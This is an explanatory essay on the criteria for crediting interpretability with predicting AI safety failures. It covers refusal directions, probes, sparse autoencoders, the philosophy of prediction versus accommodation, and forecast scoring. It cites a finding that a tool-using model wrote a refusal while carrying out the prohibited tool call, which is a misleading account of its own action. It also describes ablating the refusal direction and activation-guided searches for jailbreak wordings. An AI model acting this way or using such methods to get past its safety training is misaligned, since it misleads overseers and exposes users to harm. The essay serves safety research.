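# Criteria for crediting interpretability with predicting AI safety failures

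## Three claims that are easily confused: predicting, explaining and searching

Interpretability is the study of the computations inside an AI model, not just its outputs. Most of the work concerns neural networks, and in recent years large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts billions of numbers in such a model until it produces good text, rather than programmers writing its rules, and doesn't reveal what the numbers do. One reason to study them is safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training sometimes fails, and some interpretability researchers think that examining a model's internals can help them predict where it will fail next. People easily confuse this claim with two others, that examining the internals can help explain a failure after it happens and that it can help someone search for failures.

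### Where safety training holds and where it gives way

A language model gets its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to continue text from a very large and varied collection. Developers then train it for safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, the main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated well. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to handle them. A safety failure occurs when the model still does something this training should have prevented.

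Both methods work from examples, and no set of examples covers every way of phrasing a request. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of attacks on chat models, introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for the resulting gap. An input can fall outside the safety training data but well within what the model learned in pretraining. The model can then interpret the request but has not been trained to refuse it in that form. A safety generalization failure is a failure in a setting that safety training did not cover, such as another language or another kind of input.

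Language is the best-documented case. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, repeatedly finds that safe behaviour learned in languages with plenty of training text degrades in languages with little. Most of the studies it covers attribute this to pretraining, which concentrates safety-relevant knowledge in the languages with more text. But the review also describes work in which safety training in a carefully chosen subset of languages carried over broadly to others.

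The format of the conversation matters too. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models in a plain text chat with models that could also operate software tools. The models fully refused the prompts in the chat, but the same prompts led to many more violations once tools were available, and in some runs the model wrote a refusal while making the prohibited tool call. The evidence on modality, meaning the kind of input, is harder to interpret. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports that existing safety methods for models that take images as well as text remain fragile when a user spreads a harmful aim over several turns, but that setting varies both the modality and the length of the conversation.

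### What an analyst can see inside

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of often several thousand numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations.

A direction is a pattern across that list, often pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. To find one, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) did this for refusal and called the result the refusal direction.

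Ablation means removing or neutralizing an internal component to see how behaviour changes. If *r* is a direction of length one and *x* is an activation, the product *x·r* measures how far *x* points along *r*. Ablating *r* replaces *x* with *x* − (*x·r*)*r*, which leaves nothing along *r*. When Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely lost the ability to refuse. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions.

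*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) later tried the same ablation on four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but refusal was harder to separate from the models' general abilities than in ordinary chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes the claim that a single direction controls refusal.

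A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes probes that detected whether a deliberately planted trigger had set off a model's hidden bad behaviour. They scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as ablation.

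Researchers need to know what to look for when they use directions and probes, but not when they use a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei reported that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may play no causal part in what the model does.

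### One weak signal, three uses

Suppose an analyst computes the refusal direction of a chat model that anyone can download, using English prompts. She then measures how strongly 200 harmful requests activate that direction. In English the average is 8, compared with 1 for harmless requests. When she translates the 200 requests into a language with little text online, the average is 3, so the internal signal for refusal is weak in that language. (The numbers are invented.) She can use this result in at least three ways.

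She might publish a forecast before anyone has tested the model's safety in the language, and before she has let the model answer any of the translated requests. She writes down that it will comply with between 35% and 45% of them, against fewer than 5% in English, and dates the forecast. A month later another team runs the test. This is a prospective prediction, meaning a stated, checkable claim about a failure, made before anyone making the claim knew the outcome. The forecast can be wrong if refusal has more than one route through the model. Despite a weak reading on one direction, the model may still refuse through another route and comply with only 6% of the requests.

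Suppose instead that other people have already reported that the model complies with 38% of harmful requests in the language, and the analyst looks for the reason. She finds the weak signal and writes a paper saying that requests in this language fail to activate the model's refusal mechanism. That is a post hoc explanation, an account of a failure given after someone has observed it. It may well be correct. She can test it by adding the refusal direction back in and seeing whether refusals return. If they do, that would be good evidence for her mechanistic account, the claim that this particular internal process produces this behaviour. The explanation may also be useful, since it suggests a repair. But it can't show that the weak signal would have warned anyone, because she looked for the signal only after the failure had been reported.

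In the last version, she sets out to break the model. She generates several hundred wordings in the language, uses the refusal reading to pick those with the weakest signal, and tries them. She discards the ones the model refuses and ends up with twelve that work. This is mechanism-guided search. The twelve prompts are real vulnerabilities, and the developer will want to know about them. But she did not state a failure rate in advance, and she did not count the refused wordings against any prediction.

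Search of this kind is an established practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, describes attacks that optimize an input so that the model's activations point as little as possible along the refusal direction. It suggests that these attacks may be more efficient than earlier ones that optimized over the whole model. Efficiency is the right thing to claim for a search, and the claim needs a comparison with a search that doesn't use the activations.

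The same project can contain more than one of these. Suppose that, before trying any of the wordings, the analyst had written that the quarter with the weakest signal would succeed at least twice as often as the rest, and had then tried them all and counted the successes. Her search would then have included a prediction. The cases differ in what she committed to and when, though she may have used the same method on the activations in all of them.

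### What it takes to earn credit

Crediting interpretability with predicting a failure means claiming that nobody would have expected or found the failure without looking inside the model. Whether that claim is true is a separate question from whether the account of the mechanism is correct. The analyst's weak signal could be the real cause of the model's compliance even if people already expected what she forecast. The four questions below apply to any claim of this kind.

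A forecast needs a date and a wording that fixes what would count as a miss. "Between 35% and 45% of these 200 requests" is specific enough to be wrong, whereas "Safety may be weaker in some languages" fits almost any result. The date matters because someone who writes an account after the result can adjust it to fit, and philosophers have long argued about how much that should count.

Even the analyst's dated forecast is open to the objection that the result was already known from behaviour. Researchers had reported well before 2026 that chatbots behave worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies that found this. She could therefore have predicted that a chatbot would behave worse in her language than in English without looking at the activations. The objection wouldn't apply to a forecast that it would behave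 much worse in her language than in another with equally little training text, because the known pattern gives no reason to expect that difference.

A forecast of failure has to be compared with the failure's base rate, which is the share of comparable settings in which it occurs. If nine in ten comparable languages show compliance above 30%, someone who forecasts failure every time will be right nine times in ten without knowing anything about the model.

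The analyst's prediction needs to be compared with the behavioural baseline, which is the best prediction available without access to the model's internals. A colleague might have the same model's refusal rates in ten neighbouring languages, the results for the previous version of the model, and an estimate of how much text in the language went into training, but no activations. If the colleague predicts 36%, the analyst predicts 40% and the test gives 38%, her work on the activations has added nothing. If the colleague predicts 10%, it has added a great deal. This baseline is usually harder to beat than a base rate, because the colleague can use everything known about this particular model and language apart from the activations, not just an average.

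Interpretability research has skipped the comparison with a rival more often than the other three. Sharkey and colleagues report the complaint that the field has left out baselines that use no interpretability and has judged its tools by its own standards. They say that any safety application should be compared with the alternatives.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a real study close to the invented one, found that prompts in the languages it examined connect only weakly to the internal patterns that mark harm in English. The paper presents this as a diagnosis with strong correlational support and expressly makes no causal claim. The behavioural weakness was already well documented when the paper appeared, so on timing and novelty the general finding counts as an explanation. It could still become the basis of a prediction if someone used the strength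 of the connection to rank untested languages by how badly a model will fail in them, and then tested whether that ranking was more accurate than one based on the amount of training text.

### Why the difference matters

Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a game of cat and mouse in which attackers find a new weakness, developers patch it, and attackers look for the next. One crowd-sourcing effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A reliable prediction would let developers act before attackers find a weakness. An explanation of a past failure may improve the next patch, but developers would still be reacting to attacks.

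Amodei argues for interpretability as a safety tool on the grounds that nobody can meaningfully predict harmful behaviour or rule it out, because nobody understands the mechanisms inside the models. At present, he writes, researchers can only discover jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safety training, by finding them empirically. If they could look inside the models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. His long-run aim is a "brain scan" for the most advanced models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He bet strongly that interpretability would achieve this within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

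To do what Amodei wants, a scan has to find problems before behavioural tests do, or find problems that those tests miss. A scan could also be said to "detect" problems if it only confirmed what red teams (people who attack a model to test it) had already reported. That would be useful for diagnosis, but it wouldn't reduce the need to search for jailbreaks by testing.

Sharkey and colleagues argue that accurately predicting a model's behaviour in new situations is difficult and "arguably impossible" without understanding its internals, because a finite set of behavioural tests cannot capture behaviour that appears only in circumstances no tester foresaw. They consider prediction both harder and more desirable than monitoring. The strongest prediction they discuss is that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly, and supporting it would take substantial progress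 in the methods. They think a weaker prediction, about one particular behaviour, may be more feasible with near-term methods. If researchers could identify every component of a model and found none related to biological weapons, they could predict that the model is probably not capable of telling a user how to make one. Even this weaker prediction requires identifying every component, and according to Amodei, the features that Anthropic had found by 2025 were only a small fraction of those that probably exist.

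In the same passage, Sharkey and colleagues also hope that understanding how jailbreaks work will let researchers anticipate how users might get round safeguards. The support they cite includes the refusal-direction experiment, which is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The experiment let researchers switch refusal off from inside the model, a striking degree of control over a behaviour that anyone could already observe. Predicting the language or format in which refusal will fail without such tampering is a further step. Elsewhere in the review, Sharkey and colleagues concede that interpretability-based methods did not, at the time, outperform black-box baselines. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise described methods that read a model's internals as neither common nor known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating it.

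Barez and colleagues reviewed work on early-warning signals, which are internal changes during training that come before a change in behaviour. They found that nearly all the demonstrations were retrospective. Researchers had waited for training to finish, identified a promising signal in the completed model, and traced it back through copies saved earlier in the run. The signal may have appeared before the behaviour changed, but the researchers chose it knowing how the run ended, so their result is an explanation rather than a prediction, however early in training the signal appears.

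## Why a prediction may count for more than an explanation given afterwards

Barez and colleagues' objection to retrospective signals assumes that evidence supports a hypothesis less if the researchers already had that evidence when they formed the hypothesis. Philosophers of science have long debated this assumption. They call it *prediction* when a scientist states a hypothesis and then finds a result that it implies, and *accommodation* when she builds a hypothesis to fit a result she already has. *Predictivism* is the view that a predicted result confirms a hypothesis more strongly than an accommodated one. Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) counts Leibniz, writing in 1678, among the view's supporters.

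Eric Barnes's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a nineteenth-century dispute between the English philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. Mill replied that such successes impress the ignorant but shouldn't much impress scientists. In the next century, Karl Popper made risky predictions the mark of a scientific theory, while the economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, called the special merit of prediction "altogether imaginary".

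People outside philosophy also disagree about whether a prediction counts for more than a later explanation. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, describes asking his audiences to vote on the question. Most voters favoured prediction, but a large minority thought it made no difference. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, illustrate the majority's intuition with a scientist who privately gathers her data, announces the result as a prediction, and then obtains it again. Her colleagues would call that dishonest, and it is hard to see what she gains by the lie unless a prediction gives a theory more support.

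### A test that the hypothesis could have failed

Lipton imagines his two sons shooting arrows at barns. One hits a bull's-eye that was already on the wall, while the other shoots first and then paints a bull's-eye around his arrow, which earns him no credit as an archer. A scientist who builds a hypothesis around a known result seems to be in the second boy's position. The argument is that a result supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis could have failed to fit it. The scientist made sure of the fit beforehand, so the result neither tests nor supports the hypothesis. The philosopher Ronald Giere accepted this conclusion in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that facts used to build a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

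Lipton thinks the argument fails because it confuses the theory with the theorist. Suppose an analyst learns that a model complied with 38% of harmful requests in some language, and then writes an account implying that a weak refusal signal should produce about that rate. If the rate had been 6%, she would have written a different account. But 6% would still have contradicted the account she did write, because what an account implies depends on its content, not on when its author saw the data.

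Colin Howson, another critic of Giere, gives a case in which accommodated data clearly support a hypothesis. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and concludes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion in her draws. The data support this estimate very well, even though she built it from them.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls a test *severe* to the extent that a false hypothesis would probably fail it. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from her, someone computes a class's average score on a college admissions test and then states the hypothesis that the class has that average. The hypothesis has passed a very severe test because it could hardly fit the scores if it were false. This holds even though they built it from the data and would have arrived at a fitting hypothesis whatever the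 scores were.

Mayo's other example is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs to compare, some correlations would probably have appeared by chance even if no experience had any effect, so a researcher who picks the strongest ones afterwards hasn't tested them severely. Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo uses "severe" in two senses, one that applies to a fixed hypothesis and one that applies to a way of choosing hypotheses. She replied that both express a single idea.

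An interpretability researcher can easily run into the same problem as the infant study. Suppose she has twelve harmful requests that a model answered and twelve that it refused. She searches a dictionary of 30 million sparse-autoencoder features for one that is active on all the answered requests and none of the refused ones. If each feature were active at random on half of all requests, she should expect about two to match by chance, since 30 million divided by 2²⁴ is 1.8. Real features are active much less often and aren't independent, so the true number would differ. Still, a perfect match from a search that large is weak evidence that the feature has anything to do with refusal. The same match would be strong evidence if she had named the feature before looking at the twenty-four requests.

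### Hypotheses that fit the noise

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to data already known, is a defective method only when the scientist does nothing to guard against overfitting. A hypothesis with enough adjustable parts can overfit, which means it fits the random error in the measurements as well as the pattern. It then matches the old data better than the true pattern does, but matches new data worse.

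Statisticians have ways of correcting for this. The one that Hitchcock and Sober rely on, due to Hirotugu Akaike, estimates how accurately a model will predict new data as

log Pr(Data | L(M)) − *k*.

Here M is a family of curves, such as all straight lines; L(M) is the member of the family that fits the data best; and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose an analyst wants to relate compliance rates in ten languages to the strength of the refusal signal. A straight line has two parameters, slope and height. A curve with ten parameters can pass through all ten points. If the log probability of the data is −14 on the best line and −9 on the best curve (invented figures), subtracting *k* gives scores of −16 and −19. The line should therefore predict the eleventh language better, although it fits the first ten worse.

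Hitchcock and Sober then compare two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and predicts the rest accurately. Annie has everything from the start and fits her theory to all of it. If the two theories are the same, or if an observer can work out both Akaike scores, how each theory was made gives no further reason to prefer one as a guide to future data. If the observer knows neither the theories nor the methods behind them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she didn't overfit, and there is no comparable evidence that Annie didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hitchcock and Sober take no position on which situation is more common in science.

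In interpretability, a reader is usually closer to the second situation. Before the analyst reports a link between a weak signal and a failure, she has chosen a layer, a position in the text, a set of contrasting prompts, a way of averaging and a cut-off. Each choice works like an adjustable parameter, but is included in *k* only if she reports the alternatives she tried. A correct forecast for new languages lets a reader trust the result without reconstructing those choices.

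Lipton makes a related argument that doesn't depend on noise. Scientists want a theory to be simple and also to cover varied evidence, and these aims conflict. Someone who already has awkward data may complicate the theory to fit them, perhaps without noticing. Someone who doesn't yet know the result has no reason to do this, and wouldn't know which complication to add. Lipton compares this person to a doctor in a double-blind drug trial, whose judgement is more reliable because he doesn't know which patients received the drug.

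He also gives a simpler argument. Scientists must take old data as they find them, but they can choose which predictions to test, and those who want to persuade colleagues will choose precise and varied ones. Predictions are therefore stronger evidence on the whole, although no single result is stronger just because somebody predicted it. In AI safety, this freedom can also make predictions weaker evidence, since a researcher may choose to predict failures that everyone already expects.

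### Evidence about the predictor

Maher's contribution to the debate is a thought experiment about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 outcomes before the first toss, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out exactly as written. Both now hold the same hypothesis, T, and the same evidence, E, supports it. Yet almost anyone would bet on the second person's hundredth call and treat the first person's as a guess. If O means that E went into the making of T, the intuition is that

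P(T | E and not O) > P(T | E and O).

Maher explains this by arguing that the 99 correct predictions are evidence that the person who made them has a reliable method. In his simplest version, a predictor either has a completely reliable method or does no better than chance. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, or less than two in a million trillion trillion. Even an observer who initially gave such a method a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing should now be nearly certain that the second person has one. The first person's sequence is no evidence of a method, since anyone can recite what they have just watched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher later showed that the result also holds when methods vary in their degree of reliability.

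Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, and both people say that the hundredth will be tails. We now have little more reason to believe one than the other, although one still predicted and the other still accommodated. Lange concludes that the difference in the original case came from the apparent randomness of the sequence. An irregular string of outcomes seems arbitrary, so the first 99 are no guide to the next. The predictor's success suggests that something unnoticed connects the outcomes, but it adds nothing when everyone can already see the pattern.

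The argument supports interpretability in a limited way. If an analyst repeatedly and correctly predicts which languages a model will fail in, and nobody else can see a pattern in the list, that is good evidence that her method detects something real, even before anyone understands what. But if the pattern is obvious from the model's behaviour, her method may add nothing to the behavioural baseline. A few correct predictions are also much weaker evidence than 99 correctly predicted coin tosses.

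### The case for ignoring dates

Suppose two teams publish the same account of how a model refuses requests, supported by the same measurements. One team wrote its account in March, before the measurements existed, and the other in May, after seeing them. Whether the account implies the measurements is a question of logic or probability, so the answer is the same for both teams. A reader with both papers and all the data seems to have no reason to believe one more than the other. John Worrall, who has written on the question since the 1970s, accepts this conclusion. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), he denies that the order of theory and evidence matters at all and argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which it does.

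Opponents of predictivism also have an explanation for its wide appeal. Keynes observed that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has another reason for it, drawn from what she already knows. Her hypothesis then has the support of both that reason and the data, while a hypothesis made up to fit the data has only the data. Keynes thought that if the early hypothesis was just a guess, proposing it before seeing the data gives it no extra support.

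Howson turned this into a short derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Let *h′* imply the evidence *e* without adjustment. Let *h* be a rival with a free parameter, and let *h(a₀)* be the version that a scientist gets by setting the parameter so that it implies *e*. Suppose *h* and *h′* are initially equally probable. Since *h(a₀)* says everything that *h* says and more, it is less probable than *h*, and so less probable than *h′*. Both *h(a₀)* and *h′* imply *e*, so *h′* is still more probable after we learn *e*. This is only because it was more probable beforehand, which we can work out without knowing when either hypothesis was proposed.

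The historian Stephen Brush examined the reception of several theories, including general relativity's account of the bending of starlight, Hannes Alfvén's theories of plasma in space, and the revived big bang cosmology. He found that scientists in these cases gave results no extra weight for having been predicted in advance. He made an exception for Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table and its predictions of undiscovered elements, but Worrall and Eric Scerri dispute even that. Brush's findings don't settle whether scientists should give predictions extra weight, but they count against treating predictivism as an established rule of scientific practice. Philosophers also disagree about whether predictions should count for more in assessing climate models.

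Explaining a result afterwards (accommodation) may even have an advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that scientists are less likely to have fabricated or manipulated data they had before the theory, so we have more reason to trust the data and therefore the theory. Someone who has publicly forecast a 40% failure rate has a motive to find 40%. Having people with no stake in the forecast run the test would remove most of this worry.

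Most of the parties can agree on *weak* predictivism, which holds that prediction is a sign of some other merit, such as a simple theory, a reliable method or an absence of overfitting, while *strong* predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself. The philosopher Roger White calls the weak version uncontroversial, and it is all that a reader of interpretability research needs. The two teams in March and May were on equal terms only because the reader had the full account, all the data, and every analysis that either team had tried and dropped. Readers seldom have all of this, and when they don't, the date of an account is useful evidence about what they can't see.

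### Old failures that an account was not built from

For Popper, a result counted as novel only if nobody knew it when the scientist constructed the theory. This standard has the awkward consequence that the worth of evidence could depend on whether someone in another country happened to make an observation a month earlier. Elie Zahar and others therefore proposed a different standard. A result is *use-novel* for a theory if the theory's author didn't build the theory to fit it, even if everyone already knew it. Zahar's example is the slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory couldn't fully explain. Astronomers had known of the drift for decades, but on Zahar's account Einstein didn't use it to construct general relativity, so it could support the theory as a successful prediction would.

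Worrall argues that how evidence supports a theory depends on whether it was used to build the theory. Many theories have a core claim that leaves some quantity open. The wave theory of light, for example, says that light is a periodic disturbance, but doesn't give the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can work out that wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light forms after passing through two slits. Because she used the bands to set the wavelength, they support the completed theory only if there is independent support for the wave theory itself. If the completed theory then gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result also supports the core claim. The apparent backward motion of the planets had been known since ancient times, but it supported Copernicus's theory without any such condition. It follows naturally if the earth moves round the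 sun, while Ptolemy's followers had to add and adjust extra circles to obtain it.

The same distinction applies to a mechanistic account of an old failure. Suppose the analyst claims that the model complies whenever the reading on its refusal direction falls below some threshold. She knows that the model complied with 38% of the translated requests, so she sets the threshold to put 38% of them below it. The match is guaranteed, so it gives her claim almost no support. She then applies the same threshold to requests made while the model can use software tools, and 55% fall below it. A test from the year before had found violations on 52% of these requests. (All the figures are invented.) That result was already public, so she hasn't predicted anything in the ordinary sense. But she didn't use it to set the threshold, so it supports her account of the mechanism much as a new result would.

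The analyst may have known about the tool results all along, and they may have influenced her decision to look at thresholds. Some philosophers think that only ignorance of a result can guarantee its novelty, because a theorist may unconsciously tailor a theory to a known fact. Others, such as Jarrett Leplin, object that a theorist's private hopes and intentions shouldn't affect the standing of her theory. Worrall answers both by asking whether anyone *needed* the result to arrive at the theory, which is a question about the reasoning, not the theorist's state of mind. In the analyst's case, a second team could work from the language data alone and see whether it arrived at the same account and threshold. A dated public record of the analysis, made before the result exists, would avoid the difficulty altogether.

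An analyst who explains a tool failure after it happens earns no credit for warning of it. The failure may confirm the mechanism she proposes, which would give people good reason to take her next forecast seriously.

### Prediction as a standard for interpretability

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that studies of AI describe finished models in great detail but rarely state in advance what a model will do. The exception they name is scaling laws, formulas that use a model's size and computing budget to forecast how well it will predict text at the end of pretraining. Their criticism extends to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. They say most of this work remains descriptive, and researchers who find a mechanism in one model typically don't know whether it exists in a larger one, or in the same model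 trained from a different random start.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for using interpretability to evaluate models. Claims must be falsifiable, meaning a targeted test could show them to be wrong. They must be reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up across repeated runs and small changes to the input. And they must be predictive, so that researchers can anticipate failures that existing tests don't cover. The paper rates four families of methods and finds that none meets all three.

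| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (networks that must reach their answer through concepts chosen by experts) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps (displays of which parts of the input a model draws on) | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method gets a "yes" for prediction. The paper gives no scoring procedure, so the ratings are best taken as the judgement of people who know the methods well. It does cite specific findings for the poor rating of sparse autoencoders. In one, researchers identified a refusal feature from chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. A forecast about an unfamiliar language or format would need a feature that stays reliable across such changes.

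Lee and colleagues use a translation model to illustrate the difference between reproducing and predicting. In an imaginary set of training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and results on similar sentences would fit both readings, however many were tested. Only a sentence unlike the training data, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor, could separate them. The paper also imagines researchers who find gender and profession entangled inside a model before anyone has noticed gender bias in translation, and who then design a test for that bias. This shows what a prediction from internals would look like, but the example is hypothetical, and people in fact found the bias by other means.

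Researchers want more from an explanation than prediction. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make falsifiability part of their definition of the field, and in a companion paper they assess its methods by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. On their view, a good explanation compresses many observations into a short account from which a person can reproduce them or predict new ones. Unlike a compressed computer file, it must also help someone understand. Biderman and colleagues borrow a list of virtues from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Predictions bear mainly on accuracy and scope. They treat predictive ability as necessary but not sufficient for a scientific understanding of AI, since someone could forecast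 a property of the next model by fitting a curve to past ones without knowing why the curve holds.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi further distinguish *behaviourally* faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the model, from *explanatorily* faithful ones, whose steps also match the model's internal steps. A correct forecast is direct evidence only of behavioural faithfulness. The two would be easier to connect if only one explanation could pass the field's tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigate whether that is true.

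Researchers trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit, meaning every part of it that might do the job alone. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. To test the fit, the researchers changed the network's internal states and checked that the output changed as the algorithm implied. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

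Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. The researchers acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks and that the problem might disappear at scale, but they ask anyone who believes this to show why it would.

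Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has a single ideal explanation, the one its own computations contain. That is compatible with these results, because an ideal explanation can exist even if the available tests can't identify it. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that it doesn't matter which explanation is true as long as the chosen one predicts behaviour and lets people control it. This is reasonable up to a point for a developer who wants a warning. The rival explanations make the same predictions on the inputs researchers used to check them, but a safety generalization failure occurs on other inputs, where their predictions may differ. An analyst who uses one account of refusal to forecast compliance in an untested language may be relying on one of many accounts that fit her English data equally well. If the forecast fails, she can discard that account, or at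 least one of the assumptions she combined with it. If it succeeds, she can discard the rivals that implied a different result, while her account and all others that implied the same result gain support.

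## Novelty, base rates and how to score a record of predictions

A correct forecast is evidence against a rival account only if that account made the result less likely than the forecaster's did. Suppose an analyst's account of refusal implies a 90% chance that a model will fail in an untested language, and it does. Her success is weak evidence for her account if people who had never looked inside the model would have put the chance at 70%, but much stronger evidence if they would have put it at 10%.

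### What one success is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this difference. It is the probability of an outcome under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival:

LR = P(failure | mechanism) / P(failure | rival).

If the failure was 90% likely under the mechanism and 70% likely under the behavioural baseline, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If it was only 10% likely under the baseline, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. By Bayes's theorem, readers who see the failure occur should multiply their prior odds that the mechanism is right by this ratio. A reader who gave it a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should now give it about 24% in the first case and about 69% in the second.

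Misses count too. If the rival put the chance of failure at 70% and the model stays safe, the ratio is 0.1/0.3, and the reader's 20% falls to about 8%. Forecasting failures that everyone expects can therefore raise an analyst's credibility only a little but lower it considerably, provided that her readers hear about the misses.

Ratios for independent outcomes multiply, so it takes about nine correct forecasts with a ratio of 1.3 to match one with a ratio of 9. But tests of one model in ten obscure languages aren't independent, because one weakness could cause all ten failures. Multiplying their ratios would then count one correct prediction about that weakness as ten.

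People will often disagree about the 0.7, because it depends on the base rate, and that depends on which settings they treat as comparable. Suppose models fail in seven of every ten languages with little text online, but in only three of every ten languages overall. The analyst's success scores 1.3 against the first rate and 3 against the second. A critic will rightly insist on the narrower group, because anyone could have seen that the language had little text online without looking at the model's activations.

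### Scoring twenty predictions

A single success can be luck, so readers need a way to score a whole record. Weather forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to failure in setting *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

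Suppose the analyst names 20 settings and gives each a 0.9 probability of failure, and the model fails in 16 of them. Each of the 16 failures adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total, and each of the 4 settings without a failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.16 + 3.24 = 3.40, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.17.

A rival forecaster who has never seen an activation predicts failure with probability 0.7 in every setting. Each of the 16 failures adds 0.09 to his total and each of the other four settings adds 0.49, so his total is 1.44 + 1.96 = 3.40. Averaged over the 20 settings, his score is also 0.17.

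The skill score compares a forecaster with a reference:

skill = 1 − BS/BS_ref.

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as the reference, and negative for worse ones. With the rival as the reference, the analyst's skill is 1 − 0.17/0.17 = 0. Although 80% of the failures she predicted occurred, her work on the activations did not make her forecasts more accurate than the rival's.

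The two forecasters tie because their probabilities are equally far from the share of settings that fail. If someone gives the same probability *p* every time and a share *f* of the settings fail, the Brier score is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². Here *f* is 0.8, so both score 0.16 for the unavoidable uncertainty plus 0.01 for being off by 0.1, she by overconfidence and he by underconfidence. By the same formula, a forecaster who believes that the true chance is *q* gets her best expected score by saying *q* and not exaggerating.

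Twenty forecasts are also too few to distinguish a useful method from a useless one, unless the difference between them is large. Chance alone could easily move the number of failures by two in either direction. The analyst's skill against the same rival would have been 0.31 if 18 settings had failed and −0.19 if 14 had.

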